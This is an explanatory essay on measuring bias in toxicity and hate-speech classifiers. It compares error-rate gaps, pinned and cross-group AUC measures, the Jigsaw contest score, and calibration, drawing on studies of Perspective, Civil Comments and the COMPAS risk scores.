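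Reichert and colleagues also tested their model on labelled data from Civil Comments, with less favorable results. After they balanced the training data, the model flagged about 11% of harmless comments that mentioned an identity and 6% of those that didn't, up from 3% and 1%. They saw this as a reduction in bias because the ratio between the two rates had fallen, although the gap had grown from about 2 percentage points to 5. Their reported false negative rates of 5% and 2% are too low for a model with an AUC of 0.82, and are probably shares of all comments rather than of toxic ones. If so, the model missed about a third of the toxic comments that mentioned an identity.

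SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, came close to flagging nothing when *HateCheck* (2020) tested it on 3,728 short cases designed for hate speech classifiers. It was right about 86.6% of the harmless cases and 9.0% of the hateful ones. It flagged none of the neutral or positive statements about protected groups, such as "I live with two" followed by the group's name. Perspective, using its score for identity attacks and a threshold of 0.5, was right about only 48.2% of the harmless cases but 89.5% of the hateful ones. An auditor who tested both on harmless text alone would have recommended SiftNinja.

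### Reporting both error rates

Someone who favours judging decisions at the threshold in use can accept all of this and still argue that the auditors should have counted both kinds of mistake. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues counted both in 2024. The table gives their results on ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about minority groups in which the hate is mostly implicit.

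| Service | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% |

Perspective has the lowest false positive rate of the five and misses three quarters of the hateful statements. OpenAI's service has a slightly higher false positive rate and misses a third of them.

A report of the two error gaps should include the rates behind them. A program that flags nothing has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100% in every group, so both gaps are zero and it satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues point out. SiftNinja comes close to this. On *HateCheck*'s template cases, which differ only in the group they name, its accuracy was between 23% and 28% for all seven groups, so it treated them nearly equally while failing to protect any of them.

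A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a classifier's decisions at the threshold in use. Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this wording is vague enough to allow inadequate reporting, because the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when one class is rare. In the Civil Comments data, where 8% of comments are toxic, a filter that flags nothing is 92% accurate.

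Even complete error rates should be interpreted carefully because they depend on which comments are in the test. Beutel and colleagues found that harmless content for the group they studied was more often borderline, with human raters disagreeing about it. When they compared content with similar average ratings, the FPR ratio seems to have dropped from 5.3 to 2.6. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports something similar for language models used as hate speech classifiers. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups, but much of that difference disappeared when the wording was the same for every group. Gaps in false negatives mostly remained, so an audit limited to false positives may also rely on the less reliable evidence of bias.

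Error rates at one threshold can't show whether a bad result comes from the model or the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83, the second highest of the five services. It ranked the statements fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate it missed.

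## The case for judging the scores at every threshold

Each site that used Perspective chose its own threshold, so the developers had no single threshold at which to count mistakes. The same model's FPR gap on the forty comments is 60 points at a threshold of 0.25, 50 points at 0.5 and zero at 0.8.

Borkan and colleagues therefore argue that the developer of a shared model should look for bias in the scores rather than in the decisions at one threshold. Many customers don't use a threshold because, as Dixon and colleagues note, they use the scores to sort and prioritise text. If a moderator reads the highest-scoring comments first, a harmless comment with too high a score delays the review of toxic comments ranked below it. An FPR can't measure that problem because the software isn't flagging anything. A more useful measure is how often a harmless comment about a group ranks above a toxic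 comment about something else. AUC measures this kind of misordering, but the result depends on which comments the developer compares.

### Pinned AUC

Computing AUC separately for each group can miss the bias entirely. Dixon and colleagues show this with a simulated model that scores comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short". The model gives much higher scores to comments containing "short", whether or not they are toxic. AUC is 0.93 within each of the three sets, because the toxic comments in a set still usually outscore the harmless ones. When the sets are combined, AUC drops to 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments outscore toxic comments containing the other words. The drop shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify which word is responsible.

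Dixon and colleagues proposed pinned AUC to find which word a classifier is biased on. For each term, the developer combines comments containing the term with an equal number sampled at random from all comments, and computes AUC on the combined set. In the example, pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall", 0.84 for "average" and 0.79 for "short". All three values are well below 0.93 because the random sample always includes some "short" comments. A low pinned AUC is therefore informative only when compared with the values for other terms.

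Dixon and colleagues compared whole models by adding up the differences between each term's pinned AUC and the AUC on the combined data. In their Wikipedia experiment, this sum fell from 6.37 for the baseline to 4.07 for the mitigated model, while the control model with random extra texts had 6.84. But in their own example, the word that the model treats worst, "short", adds nothing to the sum because its pinned AUC equals the combined AUC of 0.79, while "tall" and "average" add 0.05 each.

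The same researchers advised against pinned AUC because of a more serious problem, which is that it can change with the mix of test sentences even when the model stays the same. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the Wikipedia experiment's template sentences. This left 1,136 of the 1,514 "gay" sentences, about two thirds of them toxic. The first version of Perspective's model gave every remaining sentence the same score as before, yet its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 random deletions. The model seemed less biased because the test contained fewer of the sentences it got wrong.

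The reason becomes clear when pinned AUC is split into its parts. Let *T* and *H* be the numbers of toxic and harmless comments in the random sample, and let *T*<sub>g</sub> and *H*<sub>g</sub> be the numbers among the comments with the term. The mixture then contains *N* = (*T* + *T*<sub>g</sub>)(*H* + *H*<sub>g</sub>) pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, and pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs:

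| Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | Weight | Weight before deletion | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Sample | *TH*/*N* | 25% | 26% |
| Term | Term | *T*<sub>g</sub>*H*<sub>g</sub>/*N* | 25% | 23% |
| Term | Sample | *T*<sub>g</sub>*H*/*N* | 25% | 34% |
| Sample | Term | *TH*<sub>g</sub>/*N* | 25% | 17% |

The percentages follow from the sentence counts. The old model's problem was almost entirely in the last row, which compares harmless "gay" sentences with toxic sentences about other groups. Borkan and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.57 there, against 0.98 within the "gay" sentences and 1.0 for toxic "gay" sentences against harmless ones about other groups. If the AUC within the sample was about 0.95, the weighted average is roughly 0.875 before the deletion and 0.91 after, close to what the researchers measured.

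Real data is nearly always unbalanced in this way. In the Civil Comments data, 28% of comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Borkan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the component AUCs separately, so that the number of comments of each kind doesn't affect the result.

### Five comparisons between a group and its background

Borkan and colleagues propose three AUCs and two average equality gaps as a replacement. Let *G*⁺ be the score of a randomly chosen toxic comment about the group and *G*⁻ the score of a randomly chosen harmless one, and let *B*⁺ and *B*⁻ be the corresponding scores for the background. In the probabilities used to define these metrics, a tie counts as half.

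| Measure | Formula | Value on the forty comments |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Pr(*G*⁺ > *G*⁻) | 0.92 |
| BPSN AUC | Pr(*B*⁺ > *G*⁻) | 0.875 |
| BNSP AUC | Pr(*G*⁺ > *B*⁻) | 1.0 |
| Average equality gap, harmless comments | ½ − Pr(*B*⁻ > *G*⁻) | 0.435 |
| Average equality gap, toxic comments | ½ − Pr(*B*⁺ > *G*⁺) | 0.045 |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic, and BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". A low BPSN AUC is a sign of false positives in the group, because harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments about other things. A low BNSP AUC is a sign of false negatives. In the example, the model has a problem with false positives but not with false negatives, and the subgroup AUC of 0.92 shows that it also confuses some toxic and harmless comments within the group.

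The average equality gaps compare the scores of a group's harmless comments with those of other harmless comments, and the scores of its toxic comments with those of other toxic comments. The gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5. The ideal is 0, where neither side tends to score higher, and a positive value means that the group's comments tend to get higher scores. The harmless gap of 0.435 is close to the maximum, while the toxic gap of 0.045 is small.

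All five measures are calculated from the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, which counts the pairs in which a member of one set outscores a member of another, with ties counting half. Dividing *U* by the number of pairs gives the probability in the table. For example, among the 100 pairs of harmless comments, the background comment scores higher in 5 and ties in 3, so *U* is 6.5 and the harmless gap is 0.5 − 0.065.

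Comparing every pair would be slow on real data, since the 1.8 million comments in the Civil Comments dataset form about 240 billion pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment. Sorting the comments by score gives the same answer faster. If all the comments are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, with tied comments given their average rank, and *R* is the sum of the ranks of the *n* toxic comments, then *U* = *R* − *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

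An average equality gap is also an average of error gaps. When the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen harmless comment about the group, and ties count half, the group's FPR averages 50% and the background's averages Pr(*B*⁻ > *G*⁻), which is 6.5% in the example. The difference is the harmless gap, 43.5 points. Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area between two curves, but that formula has the opposite sign from their other definitions and from their published results.

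The gaps also help identify a group shift. Lowering every comment's score by the same amount changes none of the five measures. Subtracting 0.20 from only the group's scores improves BPSN AUC and reduces the harmless gap to 0.195, but it also moves the toxic gap from 0.045 to −0.295, because the group's toxic comments now tend to score lower than toxic background comments. Better separation reduces the harmless gap to 0.16 and leaves the toxic gap at 0.045.

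### Seven simulated groups

To show what each measure can detect, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven groups, each with a different relation to its background.

| Simulated group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Harmless gap | Toxic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scores slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. Scores much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C. As B, but mostly toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
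| D. Scores much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| E. Toxic and harmless poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| F. Scores more spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| G. Scores more spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

In group A, only the equality gaps show a clear difference. A single threshold can still separate nearly all toxic comments from harmless ones in both the group and the background, so the AUCs stay close to 1. Borkan and colleagues say such a shift in scores may not matter in every application. It would matter to a site whose threshold falls within the range of scores for the group's harmless comments but outside the range for the background's.

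The shift in B is much larger, but the gaps can't grow much more. Once every harmless group comment outscores every harmless background comment, the harmless gap stays at 0.5 however far the scores rise. BPSN AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.76, so it better reflects how serious the shift is. The values for C are the same as for B, even though the group now has many more toxic comments than harmless ones, whereas pinned AUC changes with the proportion of toxic comments. In D, where the group's scores are too low, BNSP AUC falls instead and both gaps turn negative.

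Group E is the only one with large gaps of opposite sign. Its harmless comments score too high and its toxic comments too low, so the two sets of scores overlap and subgroup AUC falls to 0.93. The comparisons with the background hardly change. In group G, the wider spread also makes the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlap, which lowers subgroup AUC to 0.92. The gaps there are almost 0 because neither the group nor the background tends to score higher.

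None of the measures detects F. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest more sensitive measures for anyone who considers a wider spread harmful. They also wrongly say that a gap of 0 implies identical means for the group and the background. It shows only that neither tends to outscore the other.

All five measures can be perfect even when a threshold produces different false positive rates. Suppose every harmless background comment scores 0.20, while half of the group's harmless comments score 0.10 and half score 0.60. The group's comment scores higher in half of the pairs and lower in the other half, so the harmless gap is 0, although the mean score is 0.20 for the background and 0.35 for the group. If every toxic comment, in the group and in the background, scores 0.80, then all three AUCs are 1.0 and the toxic gap is also 0. But a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag half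 of the harmless comments about the group and none of the harmless background comments.

A defender of threshold-free measures could reasonably blame the threshold, since the same site could remove the problem by raising it to 0.7. But the site would first have to discover the problem.

### A single score for a contest

Five measures for each of many groups are hard to turn into a ranking of models. Jigsaw needed one in 2019, when it ran a contest on the Civil Comments data through Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. According to Jigsaw's slides, more than 3,000 teams took part. The scoring code in mlebench, OpenAI's collection of past Kaggle contests for testing AI agents, uses nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. The final score is

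¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × *M*(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ × *M*(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ × *M*(BNSP AUCs)

where *M* is a power mean of the nine identities' values *m*₁ to *m*₉:

*M* = [(*m*₁⁻⁵ + … + *m*₉⁻⁵) / 9]^(−1/5)

The negative power gives extra weight to the identities on which the model does worst. Suppose a model has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.60 for the ninth. The ordinary mean is 0.91, but *M* is 0.83. Raising the worst value from 0.60 to 0.70 would increase *M* by 0.06, while raising the other eight to 1.00 would increase it by only 0.02. Teams therefore had a strong incentive to work on the identities their models handled worst.

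The score leaves out the average equality gaps, so a team would lose almost nothing for a shift like the one in group A.

The mlebench code also rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 before it computes any AUC, which defeats the purpose of the measure. When scores can only be 0 or 1, AUC is 1 minus the average of the FPR and the FNR. On the forty comments, rounding reduces subgroup AUC from 0.92 to 0.75. Multiplying every score by 0.625 before rounding raises it to 0.80, even though this doesn't change how the model ranks the comments.

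### The same comparisons for risk scores

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, arrived at the same cross-group comparisons by way of risk scores, which courts, hospitals and lenders use to rank people. Their measure, xAUC, is the probability that a random positive case from one group outranks a random negative case from another:

xAUC(*a*, *b*) = Pr(*R*₁ᵃ > *R*₀ᵇ)

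Here *R*₁ᵃ is the score of a positive case from group *a*, and *R*₀ᵇ is the score of a negative case from group *b*. For toxicity scores, xAUC(group, background) is BNSP AUC and xAUC(background, group) is BPSN AUC. Kallus and Zhou measure disparity as the difference between the two.

Kallus and Zhou's main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The company behind it replied, among other things, that AUC was about the same for both groups. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on data about 6,167 of these defendants and found that AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701).

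The cross-group comparisons gave a very different result. The model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent crime in only 60.4% of pairs. With the races swapped, the figure was 81.3%. An algorithm designed to optimise overall AUC produced almost the same disparity (59.9% and 82.7%).

Kallus and Zhou nearly removed the disparity by rescaling one group's scores without changing the order within that group. This brought the two xAUCs to 72.4% and 71.6% and reduced overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. This rescaling is the same type of change as a group shift, so equal xAUCs don't show that a model has become better at judging anyone.

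They are cautious about interpreting the disparity. Reoffending rates differ between the groups in the data, and their model was well calibrated for both. Calling the disparity unfair assumes that a random innocent person from each group should face the same risk of scoring higher than a guilty one, whatever the groups' base rates. For comments, this would mean that a harmless comment about gay people should be no more likely than any other harmless comment to outscore a toxic one, even though 28% of comments mentioning gay people are toxic. Many people would accept that assumption for comments, since the writer of a harmless comment has no control over what others write about the same group.

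### The dispute over AUC

Some statisticians and computer scientists think AUC is the wrong starting point. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) reviewed its use in prisons, child welfare and schools. One example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether people leaving federal prison will be rearrested or return to custody. A 2020 government report called PATTERN racially neutral because its AUC was nearly equal across racial groups. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reject that inference, and the example of "tall", "average" and "short" shows why they are right. But their objection applies to AUC computed within each group, and BPSN and BNSP AUC were designed to address it.

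Their broader complaint is that a model with a higher AUC can make worse decisions. In one of their examples, two models rank the same ten cases, five positive and five negative, from the lowest score to the highest:

- Model C: − − − + − + − + + +
- Model D: − − − − + + + + − +

C has an AUC of 0.88 and D has 0.84. Yet with the best threshold for each, C gets 80% of the cases right and D gets 90%.

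Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that accuracy is a poor standard for judging AUC, partly because it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. They are right about that, but the example doesn't depend on accuracy. If the positive cases are toxic comments, a site that wants to catch all five would also remove one harmless comment with D and two with C. A site that refuses to remove any harmless comments would catch three toxic ones with C and one with D. Neither model is better for every site, and AUC doesn't show this.

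In technical terms, the two ROC curves cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects this to be common because developers usually compare similar models. He cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best at every threshold.

Hand's main objection is more surprising: AUC weighs the two kinds of error differently for different models. The argument has four steps.

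1. Suppose a site decides that publishing a toxic comment is *k* times as bad as removing a harmless one. For any value of *k*, some threshold minimises the total harm.
2. If the developer doesn't know *k*, it can average that minimum harm over the values of *k* that it considers plausible.
3. AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but with the thresholds distributed in the same way as the model's own scores.
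4. Each threshold corresponds to a value of *k*, and different models distribute their scores differently. So AUC uses a different set of plausible values of *k* for each model.

How bad it is to publish abuse depends on the site and its readers, not on which classifier the site uses. Hand compares using AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. The proposed replacement, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every model. Like AUC, it would not change if all the scores were lowered uniformly.

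Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, answer that Hand's result depends on users always choosing the best threshold for their costs, which they consider overly optimistic. They assume instead that all cost ratios are equally likely and that the user takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold. If positive and negative cases are equally common, the expected loss is

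¼ + ½ × (1 − AUC)

on a scale where 0 is the best possible result. Under these assumptions, a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss, and the same costs apply to every model. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of ¼, because a random threshold is often a bad one.

Hand's objection matters little for a site that only sorts comments. Flach and colleagues point out that the usual reading of AUC, as the chance of putting a random pair in the right order, doesn't depend on costs. Neither account is very realistic for a site with a threshold, because a random comment would usually score far below the thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 that most Perspective users chose. The average equality gaps have a similar weakness, because they average the error gap over thresholds taken from the group's own scores. On the forty comments, half of the thresholds used to compute the harmless gap of 0.435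 are below 0.5.

Baker and colleagues suggest partial AUC for such cases. It covers only the part of the ROC curve that matters in practice, such as the part where a site flags few comments. It also has an advantage over measuring errors at a single threshold. New data will never look exactly like the test data, so a model that works well over a range of thresholds is a safer choice. They also mention ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. But moving all of a group's scores up or down together leaves its ROC curve unchanged, so ABROCA would not detect such a shift.

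Some of the remaining objections concern properties that can be useful or harmful depending on the question. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object that AUC doesn't change when all scores are lowered uniformly, even though that would put people into different risk categories. But the same property makes AUC useful for telling whether a new model has learned anything.

Base rates are another example. Borkan and colleagues value AUC because it doesn't depend on them, but *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, treats this as a limitation because the share of flags that are correct does depend on base rates. With an AUC of about 0.70, that share falls from roughly 70% when half of the cases are positive to about 10% when 3% are positive.

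All of these measures are less precise for small groups. By a standard formula that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reproduce, the subgroup AUC of 0.92 in the forty-comment example has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.80 or 0.99. The Civil Comments data contains 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, about 21% of them toxic. An AUC of 0.90 on those comments would have a standard error of about 0.01, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to settle a close comparison between two groups.

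Baker and colleagues conclude that most of these faults would affect any measure used alone. They consider AUC useful but not sufficient by itself, and they recommend reporting several measures together. They disclose that many of their own papers rely on AUC.

Borkan and colleagues also accept that thresholds still matter when their measures are used. They write in their conclusion that understanding the bias in a model's scores "does not mean that all thresholds will have the same results", and they leave the choice of thresholds that minimise bias to future research.

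## The case for judging what a score means in each group

Suppose a moderator has two comments that both score 0.7, one about gay people and the other about road repairs. If seven in ten comments with that score are toxic whatever their subject, the moderator can treat the two alike. But if the share is seven in ten for comments about road repairs and four in ten for comments about gay people, the score overstates how likely the comment about gay people is to be toxic. On this view, a classifier is fair to a group when its scores mean the same thing for that group as for others, and a gap in error rates alone is not enough to show bias.

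Statisticians call this property calibration within groups, and they use two versions of it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses the strict version. Applied to comments, it requires that 70% of the comments scored 0.7 in each group be toxic, and likewise for every other score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) requires only that comments with the same score be equally likely to be toxic in every group, so a score of 0.7 could correspond to a 40% chance if it did so in all of them. Below, "calibrated" refers to the strict version unless the weaker one is named.

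### How error gaps arise without bias

Base rates of toxicity in the Civil Comments data differ widely between groups. Borkan and colleagues report a rate of 8.0% overall, 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 22.8% for heterosexuality and 28.4% for homosexuality. Because the rate for heterosexuality is also high, heated arguments about sexuality may account for part of the rate for homosexuality, alongside attacks on gay people.

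Now imagine a calibrated classifier that only ever gives two scores, 0.05 and 0.6, on a site with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Background | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Comments scored 0.05 | 900 (45 toxic) | 600 (30 toxic) |
| Comments scored 0.6 | 100 (60 toxic) | 400 (240 toxic) |
| Base rate | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 4.5% (40 of 895) | 21.9% (160 of 730) |
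| FNR | 42.9% (45 of 105) | 11.1% (30 of 270) |

The software flags harmless comments about the group almost five times as often as other harmless comments, so it fails equalized odds. But it applies the same standard to every comment. A comment scored 0.6 has a 60% chance of being toxic whether or not it is about the group, and the software always flags it. The gap in false positive rates arises because four times as many comments about the group get that score.

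*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the general rule. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of its flagged comments that are toxic.

1. The toxic comments that the software flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of all the group's comments.
2. For each of them, the software also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless comments on average.
3. Harmless comments make up 1 − *p* of the group, so dividing by 1 − *p* gives the FPR.

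FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the PPV is the same in two groups with different base rates, the FPR and the FNR can't both be equal, unless the software never flags a harmless comment. Forcing one of them to match can make the other much worse. To bring the group's FPR down to 4.5% while keeping its PPV at 60%, the site would have to flag only about a fifth of the group's comments that score 0.6, chosen at random. It would then miss 82% of the toxic comments about the group.

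Chouldechova used the formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The scores were approximately calibrated in the weaker sense, and at the usual cutoffs the PPV was about the same for both races. The differences in error rates that ProPublica had found therefore followed from the formula.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result without a threshold. They set three conditions:

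- The scores are calibrated in both groups.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Toxic cases have the same average score in both groups.

A classifier can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average of all the scores equals the base rate *p*. If toxic comments average *x* and harmless ones average *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to

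*y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

If both groups have the same *x* and the same *y*, they must also have the same *p*, unless *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the example above, harmless comments average 0.07 in the background and 0.17 in the group, and toxic comments average 0.36 in the background and 0.54 in the group.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human moderators who assign scores.

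Neither theorem fixes the size of the gaps, though, and a better model can make them small. If the classifier gave the same 2,000 comments scores of 0.01 or 0.95 and was still calibrated, the FPRs would be 0.6% in the background and 1.9% in the group, so the gap would shrink from 17 points to just over one. A developer who cites the impossibility results to excuse a large gap would therefore need to show that the model separates the group's toxic comments from its non-toxic ones about as well as any model could.

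### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the conflict matters less than it seems, because equal error rates are a poor standard of fairness in the first place. They start from the consequences of each decision. Applied to comments, a simple version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose again that publishing a toxic comment is *k* times as bad as removing a harmless one, and that a comment has a probability *r* of being toxic. Publishing it has an expected harm of *kr*, and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − *r*. The site should remove the comment if

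*r* ≥ 1/(1 + *k*)

The threshold should be 0.5 if removing a harmless comment is as bad as publishing a toxic one, and 0.8 if it is four times as bad. The calculation doesn't depend on the group, so if the harms are the same for every group, the threshold should be too.

An error rate, by contrast, depends on many comments that are nowhere near the threshold, a problem economists call infra-marginality. To find out whether a site holds one group to a stricter standard, an auditor should look at the comments the site is just barely willing to remove. The FPR averages over all harmless comments, including thousands that no sensible threshold would catch. If the group in the example gained another 1,000 comments scored 0.05, of which 50 were toxic, its FPR would drop from 21.9% to 9.5%, even though the site would treat every existing comment as before.

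Group thresholds change how a site treats comments, and Corbett-Davies and Goel think the change is usually for the worse. They estimated each COMPAS defendant's risk of arrest for a violent crime and assumed the best policy was to detain everyone with a risk of at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to use thresholds of 17% and 31%. The paper gives the lower threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because Black defendants had the higher false positive rate and the argument that follows only works the other way round. A court that used 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants would detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release some Black defendants who should be detained under the 25% policy. If the victims of those released mostly live in the same communities, Black people suffer the harm.

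A comment site would face a similar problem. With a higher threshold for comments about gay people, it would block fewer harmless comments but also let through more attacks. Whether this helps gay people overall depends on how much each kind of mistake harms them, which the FPR gap doesn't measure.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim by Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates push companies to build better models. Using the same data, they made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the average of their scores. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. A company judged only on the gap in false positive rates could therefore close it by making its predictions worse for the group with the higher rate.

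*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), an expanded edition of the paper, goes further. It argues that formal fairness rules typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal at once.

In their 2018 argument, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may be wrong if mistakes harm one group more than another, or if a decision affects people other than the person judged. Wrongly removing a comment arguably does more harm when the comment is about a group that other people often silence. That would justify a higher threshold for comments about that group, but the size of the difference should come from an estimate of the harm. The threshold that equalises the FPRs could be much higher or lower than the one this estimate supports.

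### Replies from the other side

People who favour equal error rates can accept all the arithmetic and still object to the result. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between the groups' innocent members is the FPR gap multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. On the imaginary site, this means that someone who writes a harmless comment about the group is almost five times as likely to lose it. That writer can take little comfort from a score of 0.6 meaning the same for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues write that the harmless members of the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

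Chouldechova thinks letting the PPV differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group, may be the best choice in some cases. She calculated that even a small difference in PPV between Black and white defendants would allow a wide range of error rates. She also checked whether criminal history explained the FPR gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

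In the law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) objects to using calibration to measure fairness. She argues that what a score means in each group bears on what to believe about a person, while fairness is usually about how to treat them. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In the example, the software makes 40 false positives and 45 false negatives in the background, but 160 and 30 in the group, so most of its mistakes about the group are wrongful removals.

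But Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the software adds to an older injustice, not as unfair in themselves. Her position is easier to defend than a demand for equal error rates, and Corbett-Davies and Goel could accept much of it. Both sides also agree that a model may need to consider group membership to be accurate. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so ignoring sex made the scores unfair to women.

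The infra-marginality argument is also weaker for comments than for defendants. A judge has to decide before anyone can know whether the defendant will reoffend, so some people will have middling risks however good the prediction is. When software scores a comment, the full text is already available. If 400 comments about a group score 0.6, a careful reader could probably sort most of them into toxic and harmless. Their middling scores mostly reflect the model's shortcomings, and a large FPR gap may mean that the model fails more often on this group. This reasoning doesn't apply to comments that readers disagree about, because no model can predict a label that the raters can't settle.

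### What a calibration check catches and misses

A check for strict calibration detects when all scores have been lowered by the same factor. Multiplying the scores in the two-score example by 0.625 turns 0.6 into 0.375. At a threshold of 0.5, the software then flags nothing, and both error gaps disappear. But 60% of the comments scored 0.375 are toxic, so the scores are too low. A check for the weaker version would miss this, because that share is the same in both groups. To catch uniform lowering, an auditor therefore has to compare the groups with each other and also compare the scores with the actual share of toxic comments.

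Passing the check doesn't show that a model has learned anything. The developer could multiply the lowered scores by 1.6, which would restore calibration without changing the order of the comments.

A calibrated model can also leave out available evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose that Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, and that Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often. If a bank scores people by postcode alone, its scores will be calibrated, but it can use them to reject nearly all Black applicants, including those whose income and credit history show that they would repay.

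The equivalent for comments is a classifier that scores them only by subject. It could give 0.28 to every comment that mentions homosexuality and 0.08 to all others. This would be close to calibrated on the Civil Comments data, but a threshold of 0.2 would remove every comment that mentions homosexuality and no others. The classifier's subgroup AUC would be 0.5, so a developer who measured separation as well as calibration would notice the problem.

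Calibration is also specific to a particular collection of comments. In the Wikipedia training data, an estimated 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a model that gave them an average score of 0.58 would have matched that share. On Civil Comments, where 28% of comments about homosexuality are toxic, the same average would be about twice as high as it should be. Developers who check calibration on skewed training data could therefore approve the bias that Dixon and colleagues set out to remove.

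### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels distort base rates and the calibration check as well as error rates. Suppose that in the two-score example, raters wrongly labelled as toxic 60 of the group's harmless comments that scored 0.6. The true share of toxic comments at that score would be 45%, but an auditor using the labels would find 60% and pass the model. The group's true FPR would be 27.8%, but the auditor would report 21.9%, because they would count 60 wrongful removals as correct.

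Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Borkan and colleagues say they assume the labels are reliable. They tried to reduce the risk by using many raters per comment and also testing on template sentences whose toxicity was clear. Using more raters averages out careless mistakes but doesn't remove a prejudice that most raters share.

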